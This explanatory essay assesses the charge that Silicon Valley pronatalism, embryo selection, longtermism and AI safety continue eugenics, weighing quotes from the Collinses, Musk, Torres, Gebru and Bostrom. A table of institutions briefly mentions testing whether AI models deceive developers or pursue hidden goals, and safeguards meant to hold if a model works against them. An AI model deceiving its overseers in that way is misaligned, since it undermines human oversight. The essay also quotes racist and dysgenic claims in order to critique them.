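# Silicon Valley pronatalism, embryo screening and the charge that AI safety continues eugenics

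## The charge, the movements it names and the terms needed

Pronatalism is the view that people should have more children and that society should encourage them to. In the 2020s it gained well-known supporters in the American technology industry, some of whom use genetic tests on embryos to choose which child to have. Critics see this as a form of the older eugenics. They also argue that effective altruism and longtermism, two movements with many followers in the same industry, descend from eugenics, and that research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), which developed largely among those followers, continues it.

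The accusation comes in stronger and weaker forms. In April 2023 Disconnect, a technology newsletter, called effective altruism, longtermism and pronatalism a "triad" at the centre of a eugenic revival, though it granted that not all of their adherents are eugenicists. In May 2024 The Conversation made the milder claim that pronatalism has "strong links" to the other two. Cockerell (2026), in *‘A hotbed of eugenics’*, connected Stanford University's early twentieth-century eugenicists to today's embryo-selection and gene-editing start-ups, whose backers include the investor Peter Thiel and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

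Malcolm and Simone Collins, an American couple who run the advocacy group Pronatalist.org, appear in many versions of the charge, and their case shows why people dispute it. They chose embryos partly for predicted intelligence, which is the practice critics have in mind. But according to The Independent, the new culture they hope to found draws partly on "Sam Altman-style effective accelerationism". Effective accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, while most people who work on AI safety want it to advance more slowly, or at least with more checks. On the question that matters most to AI safety researchers, the Collinses therefore seem to lean towards the accelerationists. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who has pressed the charge for years, thinks the difference is small. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute founded by Torres's co-author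 Timnit Gebru, quotes Torres as saying that accelerationists and effective altruists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical".

Part of this disagreement is about facts and part of it is about words, and the words are easier to sort out.

### What "eugenics" covers

Eugenics is the project of improving a population's heredity by influencing who has children or which children are born. It goes back to the English scientist Francis Galton, who wrote in the wake of Darwin, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Gebru and Torres's paper. Positive eugenics means encouraging births among people whose heredity eugenicists admire, and negative eugenics means preventing births among people whose heredity they think poor.

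Either can be carried out with or without force. Nazi Germany forcibly sterilised more than 400,000 people, according to Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*. In a radio interview with Mosley (2025), the demographer Karen Guzzo recalled that poor women, women whom officials judged feeble or unfit, and women of colour were sterilised against their will in the United States. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor who taught at Stanford in the 1960s and 1970s, wanted the government to pay Black Americans to undergo sterilisation, according to Disconnect. His proposal was a form of negative eugenics in which the choice was nominal.

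The "Better Babies" contests at American state fairs were a form of positive eugenics. In The Hastings Center's *More and “Better” Babies*, the bioethicists Daphne Martschenko and Julia Brown describe how a former schoolteacher alarmed by infant mortality started the first one in Louisiana in 1908. Participation was voluntary, but only white children could enter. Doctors and psychologists scored them on weight, proportions and mental tests. Eugenicists came to use the contests for their own ends, urging the winners' parents to have more children.

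Today's dispute concerns liberal eugenics, the view that parents may freely choose their children's genetic traits without state coercion. Martschenko and Brown speak of "free market eugenics", which works through consumer demand. Whether such choices count as eugenics depends on the definition. Malcolm Collins, quoted in *Breed or Die*, an undercover investigation by the British anti-racist group HOPE not hate, defines eugenics as a state or social group "attempting to force genetic choices on an entire population". By that definition, a couple choosing among its own embryos is not practising eugenics. Jonathan Anomaly, who advocates embryo screening, uses a definition from Charles Darwin's son Leonard, the study of heredity as applied to human betterment, and accepts the term "liberal eugenics" for what he supports. The US genome institute, which Cockerell quotes, defines eugenics as a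 "scientifically inaccurate theory" about breeding populations. That definition includes the claim that eugenics is false, and it poorly describes what a fertility clinic does.

A critic who calls embryo screening eugenics and a parent who rejects the word may agree about everything that happened in the clinic. The broad definition given above covers both forced sterilisation and embryo choice, provided that the aim is a better population and not only a healthy child. It does not settle whether a given practice is wrong. An objection to letting parents choose an embryo therefore needs its own argument, separate from the overwhelming case against forced sterilisation.

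### Pronatalists who disagree with one another

Much pronatalism has nothing to do with genes. The Conversation defines pronatalism both as any attitude or policy that favours births and as a political or religious campaign for more births among "some or all members" of a nation or ethnic group. The difference between "some" and "all" is important. Selective pronatalists care especially about births among people they think talented or intelligent.

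Birth rates have fallen, and Guzzo puts American fertility at around 1.6 births per woman, below the 2.1 needed to keep a population stable without migration. She points out that immigration has kept the American population growing, and that most people still say they want two or three children but keep putting off having them because they lack money, housing or a suitable partner. Someone can consider low birth rates a serious problem without holding any opinion about heredity.

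Many governments encourage people to have children. Frankovich (2026), in *Be Fruitful and Engineer*, mentions Japan, Australia and much of the European Union, where states pay for daycare and parental leave out of economic self-interest. American think tanks go further. According to Reason's somewhat mocking *Pronatalists want to boost fertility with blue laws and government-enlisted fertility influencers* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies wants baby bonuses, credits for parents who care for their own children, an end to marriage penalties in the tax code, Sunday closing laws and an excise tax on data use. The conservative Heritage Foundation has asked for tax credits, a "marriage bootcamp" and a uniform day of rest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Heritage Foundation attempts to reset narrative with marriage and family report*.

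Heritage is openly hostile to technological pronatalism. Star Tribune's *The group behind Project 2025 wants a ‘Manhattan Project’ for more babies* quotes a Heritage paper that rejects subsidies for egg freezing, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), surrogacy and genetic screening, and associates them with "custom lab-created babies on demand". Embryo screening is a major concern for religious conservatives who believe that life begins at conception, because it involves making several embryos and implanting the preferred one, and many of the others are discarded.

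Guzzo sorts American pronatalists into a technological camp, a religious camp and a racist camp that fears immigrants will outnumber "true Americans", though she thinks the three overlap. She accepts that the Collinses do not present race as their concern, but says that anyone who talks of using technology to have the best and brightest children is "really darn close to eugenics". The law professor Michelle Oberman, in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Oberman on the Pronatalist Problem* (2026), sees an "alliance of convenience" between technology magnates who want more births and religious conservatives who want more marriages and larger families. Frankovich reports that Catherine Pakaluk, a Catholic economist who favours some version of the cause, calls the movement "an unholy alliance". These differences matter for the charge because knowing that someone is a pronatalist does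 not tell us what that person thinks about IQ or embryos.

### What the Collinses and Musk have said about whose births matter

The Collinses came to activism from technology and venture capital. In public they usually present low birth rates as everybody's problem. In September 2023, Malcolm Collins told HOPE not hate's undercover reporter on a video call that the couple tell journalists their campaign is not just for elites, "but, in truth, we do target the elites unfortunately". He added that few people in the world affect anything, and that these "are also the people we want having kids". He later told HOPE not hate that he had been describing a marketing strategy, in which ideas have to reach elites first and then spread. That explains the remark about targeting elites reasonably well, but it does not really explain why the couple want those people to have children.

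The preference rests on a belief in dysgenics, the disputed claim that a population's heredity worsens because less able people have more children. In an August 2024 podcast, Malcolm Collins said that "the dumb ones" would make up more and more of the population and would build bureaucracies that get in the way of geniuses. As evidence he cited a study in which the average IQ of American university students fell by about 0.2 points a year. HOPE not hate checked the study and found that it attributes the fall to the growth of universities. The share of young Americans who go to university has risen from about 10 per cent in 1940 to about 60 per cent now.

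Under idealised assumptions, university expansion alone could account for the whole decline in student IQ. Suppose that IQ in the whole population keeps a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that universities admit strictly from the top. The top 10 per cent average about 126 and the top 60 per cent about 110, so expanding admission from 10 to 60 per cent of the population would lower student IQ by 16 or 17 points with no genetic change. The reported decline of 0.2 points a year comes to about 17 points between 1939 and 2022, the years the study compares. Real universities do not admit strictly by IQ, so the true effect of expansion would be smaller, but the figure cannot serve as evidence of worsening genes. The geneticist Adam Rutherford told HOPE not hate that he had seen no meaningful data showing that dysgenics is happening. Malcolm Collins has also offered a different mechanism,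 that natural selection weakened once most infants survived, and the student figures have no bearing on it.

For their third and fourth children, the couple used a screening service that predicts traits from many small genetic effects, and they ranked IQ first, above disease risks. Malcolm Collins said they would "never choose a child that is less privileged in IQ" than either parent.

The Collinses, however, publicly reject racism and ethno-nationalism, and one of their episodes is titled "Scientific Racism is for Midwits". Clearer Thinking's podcast *Why are birth rates plummeting?* (2023) covered non-coercive ways to encourage population growth. When Malcolm Collins told the undercover reporter that he would never persuade the general population to fix its declining IQ, he added, "I don't think that there's an ethical way that you can." Taken together, these statements describe selective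 pronatalism and, in the broad sense of the word, a voluntary, positive eugenics, but not a wish to stop other people from having children.

Elon Musk is harder to place, because he urges everyone to have children but sometimes singles out smart people. Most of his warnings are about how many children are born. In 2021 he said that without more children "civilization is going to crumble". At a political rally in October 2024 he advised anyone thinking of having a family to start at once and not worry about the cost, and Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying "Just have kids". But a 2015 biography quotes him as saying that "if each successive generation of smart people has fewer kids, that's probably bad". Shivon Zilis, a manager at his company Neuralink and the mother of several of his children, told the biographer Walter Isaacson that "he really wants smart people to have kids", as Business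 Insider (2023) reported. Disconnect accuses Musk of laundering eugenic views but concedes that he has not said other people should have fewer children. The Collinses' talk of dysgenics goes well beyond his remark about smart people.

### The movements on the other side of the alleged link

Effective altruism is a movement that uses "evidence and reason to figure out how to benefit as many people as ...", a phrase The Conversation quotes. Its followers first became known for giving to cheap health programmes in poor countries. Many now work on AI.

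Longtermism grew out of effective altruism. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, proposed the name in 2017 for the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists reason that future people count as much as people alive now and could be enormously numerous, so even a small cut in the chance of human extinction might do more good than a large benefit today. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay, identifies badly aligned AI and engineered pathogens as the dangers that longtermists rank as most probable. The same reasoning can make a falling birth rate look important, but it doesn't specify whose children the future people should be. Selective pronatalism requires further premises about heredity and about which people drive progress, which a longtermist may accept or reject.

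The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, a web forum whose members are strongly interested in errors of reasoning and risks from AI. Many are also effective altruists, though many are not. Gebru and Torres group both movements with five others under the acronym TESCREAL. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan calls TESCREAL "a loosely connected group of beliefs" and asks whether the label is informative at all.

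AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including harm from systems that escape human control. It includes technical work, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended, and governance work on rules for companies and states. The people who do it include effective altruists and rationalists, as well as academics, engineers and civil servants with no tie to either group.

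The charge therefore needs two links, one from pronatalism to effective altruism or longtermism and another from there to AI safety. Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, by Torres, covers the ancestry of longtermism and its connections to people who have expressed racist or ableist views. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, by Torres (2026), addresses the second link. It calls the AI company Anthropic "basically an EA organization" on the ground that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the first effective altruists. Even if that is right, it doesn't establish a connection to concerns about birth rates.

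A movement has no payroll and publishes no research agenda, so a fair test needs institutions whose main work is the study or governance of dangers from advanced AI. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Institution | What it does |
|---|---|
| MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) | One of the oldest groups in the field; now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI |
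| Center for AI Safety | Research, training and public advocacy |
| METR | Measures which tasks AI systems can complete on their own |
| Apollo Research | Tests whether models deceive their developers or pursue hidden goals |
| Redwood Research | Designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against them |
| FAR AI | Technical research, especially on how models fail under attack |
| GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI) | Policy research |
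| UK AI Security Institute | Government body that tests advanced models |
| Safety teams of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Research on, and testing of, their own companies' models |

At the three companies, only the safety teams belong in the comparison. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested in a reproductive start-up, but that alone is not evidence about the people who test OpenAI's models.

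### Five kinds of link

"Links" can mean anything from a shared premise to a joint budget. The evidence for and against the charge is of five kinds, and each proves something different.

- Shared ideas: two groups hold the same premise, for instance that future people matter. This can reveal a common ancestry or a common way of reasoning, though people regularly draw opposite conclusions from one premise.
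- Shared venue: members of both groups speak at one conference or write on one forum. It shows contact, and what the organisers will tolerate. Pakaluk has taken part in the Natal Conference, the pronatalists' main American gathering, and keeps her distance from the movement all the same.
- Shared people: somebody works in both fields, at the same time or one after the other. A career can show that skills, friendships and perhaps convictions travel between them. How much it reveals about an employer depends on the person's rank and on the dates.
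- Shared money: one donor pays for both. That is good evidence of what the donor cares about, and weak evidence about the recipients, who may not know of each other.
- Shared research programme: an AI safety institution itself studies, funds or promotes higher birth rates or the genetic selection of children. This would show that the institution has taken up the project as its own, which none of the other four can do.

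## How critics argue from pronatalism to AI safety

Pronatalists entered the argument about AI through Julia Black's profile of Malcolm and Simone Collins, which Business Insider published on 17 November 2022. The original headline was about billionaires who want to save civilisation "by having tons of genetically superior kids", and the editors later changed it to "Can Super Babies Save the World?" Within weeks, the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable genetic engineering, published *Hipster Eugenics*, a commentary that treated the couple's outlook as a blend of effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism. Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.

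The timing probably made these ideas easier to conflate. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed earlier that month, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the public face of effective altruism. But the Collinses' plans fit longtermism less well than the coverage suggested. Black reported that they believed their family would outnumber the present human population if each of their descendants had at least eight children for 11 generations. The Center for Genetics and Society checked the sum (8 to the power of 11 is 8.59 billion) and called the assumptions "completely cuckoo", partly because they require that no descendant ever has children with another. The tenth generation alone would have more than a billion members, who would all need partners from outside the family. The plan looks to the far future, but longtermism gives no reason to prefer one family's descendants to another's.

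Torres started from longtermism. *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, the first article in Torres's 2023 series for Truthdig, responded to a racist email written in 1996 by Bostrom, a philosopher and a founder of longtermism. Torres called longtermism "eugenics on steroids" and made two claims. The first was that the prejudices of twentieth-century eugenicists appear throughout the longtermist literature and community. The second was that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, they would bring about much of what the old eugenicists wanted. In that article, Torres argued only for the first claim.

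Some of the examples are stronger evidence than others. Several concern Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that became MIRI. In 2012 someone asked him to design a eugenics programme and to be creative about it, and he replied with a ten-part plan that included cash bonuses or taxes based on each child's expected value to society. Torres accepts that this was a fictional exercise but takes it as a sign of how comfortable the community is with eugenics. Torres also cites a 2019 tweet in which Yudkowsky worried about falling IQ in Norway. But Yudkowsky pointed out in the same tweet that the fall appears within families, so neither immigration nor dysgenics can explain it. His reasoning is correct, because siblings have the same parents and a decline from older to younger siblings cannot come from a change in who is having children. The tweet shows that he takes IQ seriously and knows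 the dysgenic hypothesis, but he was rejecting it in this case.

Other examples concern personal associations. MacAskill, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord all appeared on Sam Harris's podcast after Harris had defended Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, who is notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. Torres concedes that not every effective altruist or longtermist holds such views, but says that influential members have "expressed, promoted or at least tolerated" them. Appearing on a podcast is weak evidence of tolerating such views and no evidence of expressing or promoting them. Torres mentions neither pronatalism nor the Collinses in the article. Torres comes closest in a sentence about underpopulation, calling it one of Musk's big worries and connecting it with MacAskill's concern that too few researchers would slow economic progress.

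Marx (2023), whose Disconnect article *Why Silicon Valley is bringing eugenics back* put pronatalism in a "triad" with the other two movements, also objected that Musk talks as though the population were already shrinking when it is still growing. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (June 2023), Torres traced AI safety to longtermism. Torres argued that if a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would make the longtermists' vast future population much more likely to exist, then making AGI safe becomes overwhelmingly important. Torres says longtermists "pioneered the field" for this reason.

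### The argument of the TESCREAL paper

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in April 2024 in the online journal First Monday, in a special issue titled *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* and edited by Burrell and Metcalf (2024). According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the paper begins by dividing the history of eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists, from Galton until the movement declined in the 1970s, could change a population only by changing who had children, which takes generations. A second wave formed in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Second-wave eugenicists disown the prejudices of Galton's followers, but Gebru and Torres doubt this disavowal and offer the seven TESCREAL ideologies as evidence against it.

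Transhumanism joins the waves together. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. A digest of the paper by Globaia gives a connection with eugenics, or something like one, for each of the seven:

| Ideology | Core idea | Connection that Gebru and Torres allege |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman" | Huxley promoted both transhumanism and eugenics |
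| Extropianism | Intelligence, growth and lifespan can expand without limit | Leading members ranked races by intelligence on their mailing list in 1996 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon bring change too fast to understand | Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the risks to humanity's future |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and remake it | The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to build a "transhuman" successor |
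| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Members are preoccupied with IQ, and leading figures cite Murray with approval |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can tell people how to do the most good | One organisation tried out a system that scored people partly by IQ |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Bostrom wrote that a giant massacre could be a "small misstep for mankind" |

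The connections are much stronger in some rows than in others. Huxley's two roles are documented, but the remark about massacres has nothing to do with heredity or births. Indifference to present suffering is a serious accusation, but a different one from eugenics.

The critics' example closest to AI safety is a scoring system called PELTIV, or "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested it. A candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points, and points were added only from 120. People who worked on AI scored highest, and people who worked on poverty or climate change scored low. So at least some organisers were willing to use IQ to rank people's value to the movement's work. But they were ranking colleagues, and universities and armies also use mental tests to rank people. Using the measure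 did not imply a view about whose children should be born.

Gebru and Torres give four reasons for grouping the seven ideologies together. The ideologies share an ancestry, and their memberships overlap. Their followers expect a technological paradise, an apocalypse or both. Discriminatory attitudes persist among them, including the earlier eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ. The ideologies also have enormous influence, because a few present and former billionaires, including Musk, Thiel and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have put tens of billions of dollars into them.

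Gebru and Torres argue that the people now trying to build AGI inherited the wish to create a superior being from eugenicists. They consider AGI inherently unsafe because nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. They also argue that the attempt to build it uses energy and data at the expense of marginalised people. In their view, talk of extinction distracts from harm that companies are already doing, and lets companies that are racing to build AGI call themselves "AI safety" organisations. They conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

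The engineering claim, that nobody knows how to test a general-purpose system properly, doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, and many AI safety researchers agree with it. The complaint about safety branding is aimed at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the systems they warn about. It applies much less to METR or the UK AI Security Institute, which test models built by others.

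### How pronatalism joined the argument

Pronatalism is not a step in this argument. Gebru and Torres's abstract doesn't mention it, and neither the Montreal summary nor Globaia's digest refers to pronatalists, the Collinses or embryo screening. Genetic engineering appears as one of several transhumanist technologies, and the closest reference to birth rates is Bostrom's worry about dysgenics. If pronatalism were a premise, the summaries would probably mention it, though they may have left out a passing remark.

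Other writers made the connection. Luke Munn's *Pronatalism is the latest Silicon Valley trend*, published in The Conversation the following month, claims that pronatalism has "strong links" to effective altruism and longtermism, a claim that has often been repeated. Munn supports it only briefly, saying that pronatalists and effective altruists are both obsessed with "trillions of people to come" and that children become data points as a result. This describes longtermists better than it describes an effective altruist who pays for malaria nets. It also doesn't describe most pronatalists, who, as Munn himself explains, usually fear that too few workers will be left to support the old. He names no organisation, donor or programme that the movements share.

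Behrensen (2025), in *Tech Oligarchs and the Rise of Silicon Valley Pronatalism*, writes that people "often" link these ideas, but cites Munn and Torres's general criticism of longtermism, so the article adds little independent evidence of a link. Behrensen grants that not all longtermists are pronatalists, and not all pronatalists are longtermists, but maintains that "the tech oligarchs are often both". One example is the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks the planet is "dramatically underpopulated" and could support 50 billion people or more. As Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* explains, Andreessen also calls himself a "TESCREAList" and argues, in essence, that anyone who would slow AI down has the blood of future generations on their hands. His views are good evidence that enthusiasm for more people and enthusiasm for AI go together in Silicon Valley, but poor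 evidence about AI safety, because he is one of its fiercest opponents.

Planet Critical's *The Elite Are Panic-Breeding White Babies* goes further and says that effective altruism has a "fringe pronatalist movement", with Musk as a supporter. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, applies the idea of eugenics beyond births. Torres contrasts the old eugenicists, who favoured certain groups within the human species, with technologists such as Thiel who want to transform the species itself, and extends the comparison to the AI industry's push to build "digital gods". But software has no heredity, so "digital eugenics" is a metaphor, and evidence for it is not evidence about reproduction.

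The critics' argument has a gap. Some pronatalists select embryos for intelligence, which many people call eugenics. One of transhumanism's founders was a eugenicist, and some of its ideas carried over into longtermism. Longtermists then helped create the field of AI safety. These claims could all be true even if pronatalists and AI safety researchers were connected only by a distant common origin.

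### What "continuity" would have to mean

Critics who say that AI safety continues eugenics may mean that it descends from the same thinkers, that its members hold the same beliefs, that it has the same effects, or that it involves the same people and institutions. These claims need different evidence, and writers on the subject often move from one to another without saying so.

To show that AI safety descends from eugenics, historians would have to establish who read, taught or worked with whom, and that the eugenic part of the idea was passed on. The critics have a reasonable case for part of this history. Huxley promoted transhumanism. The Extropians organised the first transhumanist movement in the late 1980s, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active in it in the 1990s. Yudkowsky then founded the organisation that became MIRI, so at least one AI safety institution has transhumanist roots.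 But eugenics isn't the only ancestor, even on Torres's account. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, also traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. Pronatalism has a separate and older history. Munn describes how French campaigners after the First World War, alarmed that German women were having more children, set up organisations and lobbying groups, and how France banned contraceptives and abortion.

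To show that AI safety and eugenics share beliefs, a researcher would need surveys, or at least public statements from people who can speak for a movement, and the beliefs would have to be specific. The belief that intelligence matters is too general. The distinctive eugenic beliefs are that a population's heredity is a legitimate concern and that it would be better for some people to have children than for others. Torres has found prominent people who said such things. Quotations can show that a view exists in a movement and that holding it did not end someone's career there, but not how common it is. Torres doesn't claim that the view is universal.

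The claim about effects is the hardest to establish. DAIR says that the AGI movement produces systems that "harm marginalized groups and centralize power". Eugenics did both, but so did many other things, including colonial land law. A critic would have to show that the harm follows from the ideology, for instance by comparing companies whose founders hold these views with companies whose founders don't. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google are after profit, and a purely commercial firm might well build the same chatbot with the same faults. A critic would also have to show some effect on births to call this eugenics in the ordinary sense.

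Shared people and institutions are the easiest links to check, since staff lists, conference programmes and grants are often public. Torres points out that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge centre that studies extinction risks. This connects AI companies with groups that warn about AI. To connect either with pronatalism, critics would need to find the same people or money in reproductive projects.

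In two sentences of their abstract, joined by "as a result", Gebru and Torres go from the claimed eugenic origins of AGI research to the prejudices of AGI researchers, and then to the effects of those prejudices. Each step could be true. But prejudice is common in places with no connection to Huxley, so finding it among AGI researchers doesn't by itself show that they inherited it from eugenicists.

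### The word "eugenics" and the place of coercion

The historian Emily Merchant calls tech pronatalism a vehicle for eugenics. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, applies the term to a company that helps parents pick the embryo they find most genetically acceptable. Simone Collins once joked that her husband, Malcolm, would want the label "hipster eugenicists" on new business cards. But she has since insisted that the couple advocate "fairly vanilla" transhumanism and that nobody should call it eugenics. She argues that they eliminate no one, because all the embryos they reject are their own. The Center for Genetics and Society replied that "that ship has long since sailed", since Huxley and other early transhumanists were eugenicists. This reply addresses the origins of transhumanism but not her point about what she and her husband do.

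Jonathan Anomaly argues in his 2018 paper "Defending Eugenics" that eugenics "does not commit us to endorsing state-sponsored coercion". He and Simone Collins both defend choices that parents make without compulsion, but they disagree about whether those choices should be called eugenics.

If eugenics requires force, then even the "Better Babies" contests were not eugenics, which is very hard to accept. If it doesn't, then embryo selection can qualify, but calling it eugenics is no longer enough to condemn it. *What is eugenics?* (2026) proposes a definition between these two. A eugenicist cares about the future genetic stock and also wants to restrict reproduction among people he or she thinks inferior, "either through stigma or force". The paper does not call embryo selection in itself eugenics, because couples use it for reasons that range from eye colour to a grave inherited disease.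 The Collinses would be a borderline case. They care about the genetic stock and would force nobody, but Malcolm Collins comes at least close to stigma when he talks about "the dumb ones" having too many children.

Torres doubts that the line between free and forced eugenics would hold, and wrote in the primer for Truthdig that the old and new kinds are "really not so different in practice". One of Torres's examples is Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who has defended human enhancement and once argued that moral enhancement should be compulsory. Many choices are also neither fully free nor forced. The taxes in Yudkowsky's imaginary programme would leave every couple legally free to have a child, but would burden a poor couple far more than a rich one. A defender of liberal eugenics who relies on the absence of force needs to say whether financial pressure counts as force.

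Two other objections to embryo selection don't concern coercion, and calling both "eugenics" obscures how little they have in common. Martschenko and Brown object that the tests are prohibitively expensive, so that tech leaders are in effect encouraging "a select group" to have the most and the "best" children. *Meet Pronatalists* (2023), by the American anti-abortion group Students for Life, holds that frozen embryos are already individual persons and that selecting among them is wrong because it values some human lives above others. Lower prices would answer much of the first objection but not the second, which would apply equally to parents who screen for a fatal disease.

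### Whether shared roots are enough

The best-known reply to the TESCREAL argument, by Brennan in the magazine Asterisk, barely discusses eugenics. Brennan argues that the bundle groups together people who disagree about nearly everything that matters in practice. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to AI research because he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks delay would itself cause deaths. Brennan accepts that they share some assumptions: that human minds are not unique, that the future will become very strange very soon, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to the stars. But Brennan compares this to how American Republicans and Democrats would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Brennan thinks Torres mistakes the premises of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone in it. Plenty of effective altruists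 worry about AI without being transhumanists, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

Gebru and Torres acknowledge that people who work on AGI may not hold these views, or even know how close they are to them, but argue that the ideologies still drive the race to build it. Torres compares the ideologies to a conurbation, a cluster of towns that have grown together until nobody can find the borders. On this account, the ideological origins that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share matter more than their disagreement.

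That seems right as an explanation of how people in Silicon Valley talk about AI, and Brennan more or less agrees. But as an argument about eugenics, it proves too much. Huxley also helped found the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, while he was president of the Eugenics Society, and hardly anyone thinks wildlife conservation continues eugenics. A critic will say that the cases differ because transhumanists kept Huxley's aim of improving the human species and conservationists did not. That is a fair reply, but it makes the charge depend on which eugenic beliefs a movement has kept, rather than on its roots alone.

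Transhumanism overlaps with eugenics. A transhumanist who wants to improve the species by choosing or altering embryos is practising eugenics in the broad sense of the word. But transhumanists also want longer lives and brain implants for living adults, neither of which would change anyone's heredity. A person can support these aims without supporting embryo selection, or the reverse. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in dismissing as farcical the claim that transhumanism "is the same as eugenics", though it grants that some longtermist proposals might worsen inequality.

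Brennan's argument also has a weakness, because disagreement within a movement doesn't show that its members have nothing objectionable in common. The old eugenicists disagreed too. Huxley came to think in the 1930s that eugenics should reject racism, but he remained a eugenicist. If most longtermists believed that the wrong people were having children, their disputes about AI would not refute the charge of eugenics.

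The reply works better against the step to AI safety, where the disagreements are about what an institution should do. Slowing AI down and speeding it up are opposite programmes, even if their supporters had the same early influences. Torres, as Brennan notes, favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has also called for "lower birthrates, not higher". The leading critic of the bundle is therefore closer to MIRI than to Andreessen on AI, and disagrees with the pronatalists on birth rates.

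## What longtermist authors wrote about birth rates and intelligence

Critics who say AI safety continues eugenics repeatedly cite a few longtermist texts: a passage on "dysgenic" pressures that Nick Bostrom published in 2002, an email he wrote in 1996, a paper on choosing embryos for intelligence, and a few pages on falling fertility in William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. The quoted sentences usually seem milder in context, though not harmless.

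### Bostrom's passage on "dysgenic" pressures

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists ways humanity could lose its future and sorts them into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into posthumans. "Shrieks" are posthuman worlds that realise very little of what is desirable, and in a "whimper" a posthuman civilisation gradually loses whatever people value. Within each group, Bostrom ranked the dangers roughly by how probable he thought they were.

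"Existential Risks", Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper, ranks what he called "dysgenic" pressures third among five "crunches", scenarios in which humanity survives but never develops into posthumanity. He put them below the exhaustion of natural resources and a world government or other rigid social order that stops progress, but above the possibility that the technology needed to become posthuman proves too difficult. He argued in three sentences that an advanced civilisation may need a large enough share of intellectually talented people, and that in some places people with more intellectual achievement seemed to be having fewer children. If that went on for long enough, he wrote, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species", which he named *homo philoprogenitus*, lover of many offspring.

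He then gave three reasons not to worry much. First, IQ scores had risen dramatically for a century (the Flynn effect), though he thought it unsettled whether the rise reflected real gains in ability. Second, genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and long life. Third, natural selection is so slow that other developments would make the question irrelevant. He ended his discussion of crunches by adding that they seemed much less probable than bangs and should not "play a dominant role in our thinking". Badly programmed superintelligence, by contrast, is fourth on his list of bangs. He left "gradual loss of human fertility" off that list because he thought it too unlikely to end the world.

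The first reason is weak. Better schooling and nutrition could raise test scores while the underlying genes got worse, so the Flynn effect doesn't refute the dysgenic hypothesis. The point about time is much better, and a rough calculation supports it. Suppose parents, weighted by number of children, average one IQ point below their generation and pass half of that gap on to their children genetically. The average would fall by half a point per generation, or less than two points in a century. Bostrom expected technology to transform the world well before this could matter. But he also said the crunches would deserve a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially, and critics could fairly quote that exception.

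Vice mentions critics who consider Bostrom's "concern" about dysgenic pressures eugenicist. "Concern" is a strong word for a danger he raised and set aside within four short paragraphs. But he did treat the mechanism as possible, and he counted genetic choice by parents among the reassuring developments, which shows sympathy for liberal eugenics. He proposed nothing about who should have children.

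### The 1996 email and the apology

In 1996, as a student in London, Bostrom wrote on the Extropians' mailing list that Black people are "more stupid than whites" and that he liked the sentence and thought it true, according to Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*. He then used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear such a statement. He published an apology in January 2023, after learning that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material.

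In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email disgusting and wrote that it did not represent his views, "then or now". He did not say whether he thinks genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, writing that this was not his area of expertise and that he would leave it to people with more knowledge. He asked himself whether he supports eugenics and answered "No, not as the term is commonly understood", but said he broadly favours wide parental choice in genetic screening, including some uses that would count as enhancement rather than medical treatment. Oxford University investigated and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and found his apology sincere.

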